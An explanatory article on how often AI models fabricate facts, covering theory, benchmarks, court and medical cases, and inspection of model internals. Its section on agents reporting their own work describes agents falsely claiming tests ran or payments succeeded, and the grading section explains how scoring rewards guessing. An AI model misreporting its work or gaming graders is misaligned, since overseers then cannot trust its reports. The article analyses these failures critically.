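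The exact lower bound is the 20% minus δ, 2/|E|, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the bound is about 18%. With one million, it is about 8%, because the last term, which allows for chance variation, is larger for smaller samples.

Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek's V3 model counted two or three Ds in the word "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Longer reasoning can therefore fix some errors, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

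### A model that abstains

Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny that language models must fabricate, though people often cite their work as proof of it. They describe a simple program that never fabricates because it answers only what it can with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program escapes the bound because its δ is very large. It says "I don't know" nearly all the time, which people seldom write. The theorem applies to models that reproduce the statistics of ordinary text, and post-training can move a model away from those statistics.

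Some stronger claims that fabrication is inevitable have the same gap. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no model can be free of fabrication. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But the proof allows the model to answer only yes or no, so it doesn't cover a model that can also decline to answer.

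### Limited memory

A model could avoid fabricating by declining to answer if it could reliably distinguish the facts it has learned from everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a reason it can't.

A doorman with a long guest list can remember only the first three letters of each name. He lets in every guest, but also any stranger whose name starts with the same three letters as a guest's, and he is equally sure about both. If he could remember four letters, he would let in fewer strangers.

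Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory does best by behaving like this doorman. They assume that the facts follow no pattern and are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims, that the training data are perfect, and that the model has a fixed amount of memory for these facts. They also count anything the model was not taught as false, which makes the task easier because the model never has to judge an unfamiliar truth. Under the usual training penalty, the best the model can then do is give every fact the same high confidence score, give that same score to a fraction q of the falsehoods, and give the other falsehoods a score of zero.

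The fraction q depends only on the memory available per fact. With b bits per fact, q = 2⁻ᵇ, so 10 bits let through about one falsehood in 1,000, and each further bit halves that. If 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are real product codes, a model with 10 bits per code could not distinguish about ten billion false codes from the real ones.

No cut-off on the confidence score can remove these falsehoods, because any cut-off that rejects them also rejects the facts. This limits the popular remedy of letting a model answer only when its score is high. Makers could, however, achieve a better trade-off by training for it. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with 10 bits per fact that refused half of the facts it was taught could cut false acceptances from one in 1,000 to about one in four million. That trade-off would often be worthwhile in a high-stakes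 role.

Small-scale experiments support the theory. Guo and Li trained very small networks, with between about 9,000 and 33,000 weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings received scores as high as the true ones. They then trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion weights, on 10,000 random numbers or real book numbers, and it stored only 14 to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. A frontier model has far more memory, but it also needs that memory for language and reasoning. These experiments can't show how much is left for details such as the page references of old judgments.

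### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask for the simplest property of a model that makes fabrication unavoidable. Their answer is that the model sometimes says things that were not in its training text. They call this innovation and measure it as the share of the model's output that is new. With a probability of at least 1 − ε,

false share ≥ new share × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

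where |U| is the number of possible statements that the training text does not contain, K is the largest number of statements that could be true, and ε is any small error probability larger than K/|U|. Suppose that at most one unseen statement in a million is true, and take ε as 1%. Then at least 99.99% of the new statements are false. More training text does not help as long as the model keeps saying new things.

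Taken literally, this result is plainly wrong, because language models regularly write sentences that are both new and true. It follows from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so the training text gives no evidence for one over another. That assumption is roughly right for birthdays but quite wrong for arithmetic. Das and Srivastava also assume that true statements are rare, that the training text is entirely true, and that the model writes without a prompt. They tested toy models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the judges decided only whether each output could pass for a review, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the outputs were true.

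The result is different when a subject does have structure. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) starts from an earlier theorem about a program that sees example strings from an unknown language. If the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, the program can make a finite number of errors and then produce new, correct strings for ever. This setting is as idealised as the other one, but together they show that a new statement is riskier the less information the model's training provides about it. Fabricated citations are a typical case, because case names and page numbers have an obvious form but almost no pattern in their content.

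Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback may let a model keep producing new statements with fewer errors, if people or programs check its output and its makers retrain it on the results. The outcome then depends largely on what the feedback rewards.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know an answer will therefore score higher on average if it guesses. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

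Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A says when it is unsure and never fabricates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on every test that grades answers only as right or wrong, so a company that wants to lead the rankings will release Model B. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way and gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a fabrication. They conclude that adding another test for fabrication would do little while all the other tests reward guessing.

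Their remedy is to change the scoring of the tests that companies already care about. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. At 95% it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. At exactly 90% the two choices are equal. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

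The same formula can be used to set the threshold according to the harm an error would cause. If a wrong drug dose is 1,000 times as bad as a right one is good, the penalty should be 1,000 and the threshold about 99.9%. Kalai and colleagues think penalties based on real harm are impractical for general tests, because the harm differs from one use to the next. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. A hospital choosing a system for one defined job could more easily set its own threshold based on harm.

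Penalizing wrong answers can only help a model that has some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models do have such signals, both in their answers and in their internal activity. One such signal is inconsistency. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, there is good reason to believe none of them. But if Guo and Li are right, some falsehoods will carry the same signals as facts, and better scoring will not remove those falsehoods.

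### Measured rates, from November 2025 to October 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the company filtered them for difficulty. In one, models must give the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units; "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The models have no search tools, and they are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

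The test's two main figures are a net score and a "hallucination rate". The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate, which is easy to misread, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions).

At the launch in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the 61% of questions it failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about half of all the questions. The best net score was 4.8, from Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

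OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later raised the best net score on the original questions to 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and named the new set v1.1. Most models score lower on it, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%.

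The other figures can be calculated from these two. Let c be the percentage of right answers and w the percentage of wrong ones. Then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c). Together these give 1.11c = 65, so c is about 59 and w a little under 5. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in 14 of Carbon's answers was wrong. The figures in italics in the table come from the same kind of calculation and are rounded.

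| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | "Hallucination rate" | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | *49%* | *12%* | 81% | *−10* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | *31%* | *33%* | *49%* | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | *22%* | *10%* | *69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | *59%* | *5%* | *37%* | 11% | 54 |

The table shows progress in both accuracy and abstention. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new set and gets far more right than the 2025 models did, but it still usually answers when it should abstain. Carbon is somewhat less accurate but abstains much more often, and Fable 5.1 gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Carbon does.

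Which of the two models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. The test itself deducts 1 point per wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at anything above 50% confidence, and Carbon then leads by 54 to 46. With a 9-point penalty, which raises that threshold to 90%, Carbon would score roughly 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Both might do better if their instructions stated the penalty, since they could then abstain more. Still, anyone choosing between them for a high-stakes role by accuracy would have picked Fable 5.1, the worse choice here.

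The hallucination rate alone is also an unreliable guide, because a model can reach a rate of zero by never answering. Its net score would then also be zero, which would have put it fourth in November 2025. On the original questions, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new set, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

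Scores on a published test could also rise because companies train their models on the questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. So there is no sign that leaked questions explain the improvement.

None of these percentages is a failure probability in the safety-engineering sense, because the company chose the questions for being hard for models. A model should do much better on common drugs or famous cases, and could do worse in a role that involves many obscure facts. The figures do show that makers have cut fabrication a great deal in under a year, at least on questions answered from memory, but the best result still includes a wrong answer to about one question in 22.

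### When the model has the source in front of it

Many systems in use rely on retrieval instead of the model's memory. A search program finds passages relevant to the question, and the surrounding program adds them to the text the model receives. According to Guo and Li's theory, this helps because the facts are in an outside store, so the limit on the model's own memory no longer matters. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced fabrication.

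Letting a model search for information does not end fabrication. The search may find nothing useful, and a model trained under right-or-wrong grading will then tend to guess. The model may also search for the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues point out that it needs some knowledge of its own to search well, for instance to recognise an abbreviation. Even with the right document, the model may contradict it, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. Miscounting the letters in "DEEPSEEK" is an example, because the question itself contained the answer.

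Errors of this last kind do not show up in AA-Omniscience, which gives the models no documents. A model's score there therefore does not show how accurately it would quote or summarise a contract. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test of legal work, in which agents read case documents and write memos or summaries. It uses 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. In the first version, a single AI judge marked the work against a list of criteria. The current version has three judges and also checks each piece of work against the source documents. A memo that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

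A second advantage of a supplied source, which may matter more in high-stakes work, is that a person, or in simple cases a program, can check the model's claims against it and catch errors. When a model answers from memory, the reader has nothing to compare the claim with. A check against a source would have exposed within minutes the fabricated judgments that lawyers have submitted to courts.

### When an agent reports on its own work

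An agent can fabricate claims about its own actions, such as reporting that it ran the tests when it did not, or that a payment went through when the bank's system rejected it. Rare facts and limited memory are poor explanations for this, because the result of each command is normally in the text the agent has just received.

The way AI systems are graded may be part of the explanation. SWE-bench, a popular test in which models repair software, gives a point if the repair passes a set of tests and nothing if it fails. An agent that admits failure gets the same zero as one that falsely claims success. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office work, grades the final state of a company's databases. That is a sensible way to measure the work, but it doesn't grade the agent's own account of it, so training agents on such tests gives them no reason to report accurately.

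Low rates on AA-Omniscience also don't show that a model will report its own work accurately. A model may decline to guess the energy content of coke and still, as an agent, describe a failed task as finished. The program running the agent can keep its own log, and anyone who checks that log can easily spot the false report. But a supervisor who reads only the agent's summary will miss both the failure and the false report.

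## What has happened where AI already does high-stakes work?

A fabrication does harm only if nobody catches it, so test scores alone don't measure how much harm fabrications do in practice. Courts offer the best public record of fabrications, because the opposing side has a strong incentive to check citations and judges write down what went wrong.

### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had filed a brief citing at least six judgments that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

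In April 2025, the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin began collecting decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-fabricated material. His AI Hallucination Cases database also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

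Part of the apparent decline is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database. On 17 May 2026, it held 1,455 cases. The November figures imply that about 1,630 decisions had been made by that date, assuming the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, so about 175 were still missing in May. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

The total is also too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives three likely reasons: many fabrications go unnoticed, judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, which seldom publish them where Charlotin could find them.

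Most of the people caught submitting AI errors to courts are not lawyers. *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) summarises an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Of 3,609 individual errors, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes mistakes more often, because he doesn't know how many documents each group writes with AI.

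Penalties have grown since 2023, though unevenly. American courts have imposed more than $1.15 million in recorded fines and costs. Oregon's Court of Appeals has fined lawyers $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation. At those rates, a lawyer with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations owed at least $16,500, but the court capped the fine at $10,000, according to Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*. His opponents had told him about the false citations in April 2025, and he did nothing for seven months.

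Sometimes courts penalize the client as well. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed false citations in two more documents, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

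Large firms have review procedures that should prevent AI errors in court filings, but several have failed. An Illinois court fined one firm $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000 over a filing that other partners had reviewed. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. Another firm, with more than 1,600 lawyers, paid $55,721.20 to cover two opposing parties' legal costs in a bankruptcy case. It then required its lawyers to check every citation themselves, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). In Louisiana, a clerk caught false quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Anthropic's Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, with seven false or misrepresented quotations, according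 to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined him $1,000.

In all these cases somebody caught the error before the court relied on it, but the database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it doesn't measure how many went unnoticed. The check is also weaker when a judge makes the mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) mentions fake citations from prosecutors and even from judges. A judge's error may stand until someone appeals, and a defendant who can't afford a lawyer may never do so.

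Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's researchers compared complaints from four state courts with filings known to contain fabrications and with filings from before ChatGPT. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one commercial-style detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With use growing this fast, even a constant number of cases involving fabrications would suggest that the share of AI-assisted filings with such problems is falling.

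### How often legal research tools are wrong

Controlled tests can measure how often models give false citations, because the total number of citations is known. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% of GPT-3.5's were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false citation 22% of the time at the lower rate and 74% of the time at the higher. The test counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference didn't match, so a real case cited for something it never decided passed as correct.

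Newer models may have largely stopped fabricating citations. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a report in *Nature* on an analysis of 20 models released up to late 2026, in which the newest almost never invented a source. The analysis covered academic references, not court cases, and appeared in a blog post without peer review. People also still use older models.

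Specialised legal AI tools search a legal database before they answer. In *Hallucination-Free*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) ran the first preregistered test of the main commercial ones, publicly fixing their method in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Even when such tools retrieve real cases, they can misstate what a case decided.

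In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested Westlaw's and LexisNexis's survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law in the US, on which people's benefits depend. They compared the answers with a table that government lawyers spend six months a year compiling. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the table but also reported 596 that weren't in it, while LexisNexis's tool missed 71% of the laws in the table. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, which may have reduced its accuracy.

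STARA, a research tool built by some of the same researchers, scored 83%. When the researchers checked its apparent errors, many turned out to be laws that the government lawyers had overlooked, and its corrected score was 92%. The researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so the true gap may be smaller. Nobody had noticed the omissions in the lawyers' table, which shows that expert work can also be unreliable.

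Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split answers into separate claims and checked each one. Their best system combined a simple keyword search with GPT-5. On European data-protection law, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Questions that rested on a false premise caused particular trouble, and a worried litigant is quite likely to ask one.

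| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025 | A citation of a nonexistent or mismatched case | 1.2% to about 25% of citations |
| Magesh and colleagues, commercial tools | A hallucinated answer | 17% to 33% of queries |
| Afane and colleagues, commercial tools | A wrong yes or no | 36% and 42% of questions |
| Afane and colleagues, STARA | A wrong yes or no | 17%; 8% after corrections |
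| Das and colleagues, eight research systems | An answer with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim | 8% to 48% of answers |

These rates can't be compared directly, because each test measures something different. They are also little help in judging whether AI is worse than the alternative. In 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products matched or beat the lawyers. Alexi, which makes one of the products, put its product's accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71% in a press release on Business Wire.

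So a lawyer who uses such a tool and then reads the cases may well do better work than one without it. Problems arise when lawyers don't read the cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Liu and colleagues note that invented citations were rare before language models, so a lawyer could reasonably assume that a case with a name and a page number existed.

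Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs and had a GPT-5 agent with access to a legal database look for them. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only about half of the wrong page references. Judging from its combined score for errors caught and false alarms, about six in ten of its warnings were false, so a busy clerk would soon learn to ignore them.

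### Notes, advice and scans

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Often the only person who can spot an invented symptom is the doctor who was in the room. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes against the transcripts. They found 191 fabricated sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one major fabrication for every five notes. The notes also left out 3.45% of the relevant sentences in the transcripts. The figures pool several versions of the software, some of which did much better than others, and several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells it.

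These errors are in drafts that a doctor has not yet read. The study did not measure how many remain in the patient's record or how many patients are harmed. An audit in Ontario also found wrong information, missing information and fabrications in note-taking tools meant for the province's doctors, according to a Canadian news item reposted on home.social.

The most encouraging result for language models in clinics comes from Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics, where some clinicians had an AI assistant and others did not. The assistant read the record during the visit and warned the clinician when something looked wrong, but the clinician made every decision. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and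 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study has not yet shown that the assistant improves health. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, ran the study with Penda.

An assistant of this kind is a second reader. If it misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it. If it raises a false alarm, a trained person can overrule it, though this takes time and attention. Harm occurs when a clinician believes a confident false warning and abandons a correct decision.

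The evidence from breast screening is stronger, though it comes from software that scores images rather than writing text. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to one in which AI sorted the scans by risk and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading for the radiologists. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. But a later report from the trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found no increase in cancers that appear between screenings, which are the ones that screening missed.

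A chatbot may not help patients who use it by themselves. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted a language model, and the others could use whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them. They left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the model's answers. Exam scores would not have revealed this problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

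Fabrication also reaches medicine through the research literature. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, or one in 24,000. The rate per 10,000 papers rose from about four in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rest, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz told CBS News that an AI app had inserted a false reference into one of his own papers, and that it passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed.

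*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a far higher estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025, based on 111 million references in four archives. Those archives include preprints, which appear before peer review, but that hardly explains a 36-fold difference. Topaz's team counted a reference as invented only if its title was missing from four large databases. Even a study with a proper denominator can therefore be far off if its test for invented references is too strict or too loose.

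### Statements by governments and companies

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report on how the country enforces its welfare rules. The report cited works that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, both apparently produced by AI (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's caught the errors. A university researcher, who had no obligation to check the report, noticed them after the department published it. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of its fee.

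In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a false statement by its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, ruling that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

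The sum was small, but the principle gives companies a reason to check what their chatbots tell the public. It helps only people who find out that they were misled and can prove what they lost. Someone wrongly told by a chatbot that they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York City's chatbot for businesses gave illegal advice. No one has counted how many owners followed it.

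### Autonomous weapons

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 was partly about reliability. The company already supplied its models to the department but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. In a statement of 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

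The department replied that it wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could dictate how the armed forces use what they buy. Its spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order.

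Amodei made a claim about how well the technology works, and the department responded with one about who gets to decide. Neither published a failure rate. A company that gives up business by calling its own product unfit is more credible than one that praises its product, though Amodei's company also had reasons of principle and reputation. Tests of 15 models by Rabanser and colleagues give his claim some independent support. They found that over two years, successive models completed more tasks but became only slightly more consistent and predictable. Those tests used office and customer-service tasks, which are very different from combat. In war, an attack on the wrong target may also destroy the evidence that the target was wrong.

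### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

The number of cases on a list like Charlotin's is the product of five unknown quantities: how many documents people write with AI, the share that contain a fabrication, the share of those that the user fails to correct, the share of those that somebody else catches, and the share of catches that reach the list.

A list of known AI fabrications in court filings could grow by 400 cases in a quarter under very different conditions. Suppose people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 4% of the drafts contained a fabrication, and users missed a fifth of those. That makes 800 bad filings, so if half reached the list, another 400 did not. Now suppose people filed two million documents, 1% of the drafts contained a fabrication, and users again missed a fifth. That makes 4,000 bad filings, so if a tenth reached the list, 3,600 did not. The model in the second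 example fabricates less often, but nine times as many bad filings go undetected.

Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to learn what kinds of failure occur, not to calculate rates. They want operators to publish how much their systems are used, for instance in hours of work or calls to software tools. Driverless-car companies already report miles driven, so people can debate their crashes per mile. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for the break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026, because they don't know how many test runs ended without one.

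A court could instead take a random sample of 1,000 filings, look up every citation and get a usable estimate within weeks, one that includes fabrications no opponent had noticed. Clinics have come closest to this kind of checking. They also have the clearest evidence of net benefit, in Swedish breast screening and, with more reservations, in Nairobi. In both, a trained person saw the same patient or scan and could disagree with the software. AI legal research probably has a net benefit too when a lawyer reads the cases, though nobody has measured whether clients fare better. A good trial of people asking a chatbot about their own symptoms found no benefit, and there is no public record for fully autonomous weapons.

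## How much of an AI system can be inspected, and does trust require it?

When a machine has no long record of use, an engineer can sometimes inspect its parts instead. A language model's developer can copy, measure or change any of the model's weights, but it is hard to predict from them what the model will do.

### A boiler plate, a program and a file of weights

Three measurements tell an inspector roughly how hard the steam in a boiler is pulling at the shell:

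stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

At 110 psi, a boiler shell with a 20-inch radius and quarter-inch plate carries a stress of 8,800 psi. If the iron fails at 50,000 psi, it can withstand more than five times that stress. If rust removes half the plate's thickness, the stress doubles, but an inspector can measure the thinning with a gauge. Cracks and bad rivets complicate the calculation, but inspectors know where to look for them.

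Program code has no such formula, but a reviewer can read it and follow each branch. The main obstacle is length.

An inspector can't read a file of weights the way they can read code. The same numbers are used in adding, rhyming and naming drugs, so the inspector can't point to the ones that handle dosage. Anyone with the file can run the model on a particular prompt and see what it does. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, and nobody has a formula, like the ones engineers use for stress, that predicts the model's behavior on all the others from the prompts already tried.

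### Features and circuits

Interpretability researchers try to work out why a model behaves as it does from its weights and internal activity. A model passes each token through a stack of layers and, after each one, represents the token as a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. Researchers generally think that a concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list. The list can represent more concepts than it has numbers because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

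The tool that takes the least work is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers and calculates the pattern that best separates the two groups. A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) adds that a probe may pick up information that the model holds but doesn't use.

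A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of suspects. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where the d's are patterns from a large fixed dictionary and nearly all of the a's are zero. Researchers call each pattern a feature, and they label it by reading the passages in which it is most active. They then trace which features strengthen or weaken which later ones, and call the resulting diagram a circuit. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes a well-studied case in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it joins the two names and looks up what goes with them at the word "Jordan". It retrieves "basketball" there, but also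 "Chicago", before anything in the sentence has called for a sport.

There is no agreed measure of how much of a model's behaviour such diagrams explain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that circuit diagrams gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose those prompts, so the figure doesn't show what share of a hospital's prompts an inspector could explain.

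### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, went looking for the part of a model's internal activity that it could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to an activation there would change the model's final activation, at that token and at all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in this layer's activation)

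J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian, so the tool is called the Jacobian lens. To use it, a researcher multiplies an activation by J and converts the result into word scores the same way the model converts its last layer. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what happens to follow in one text.

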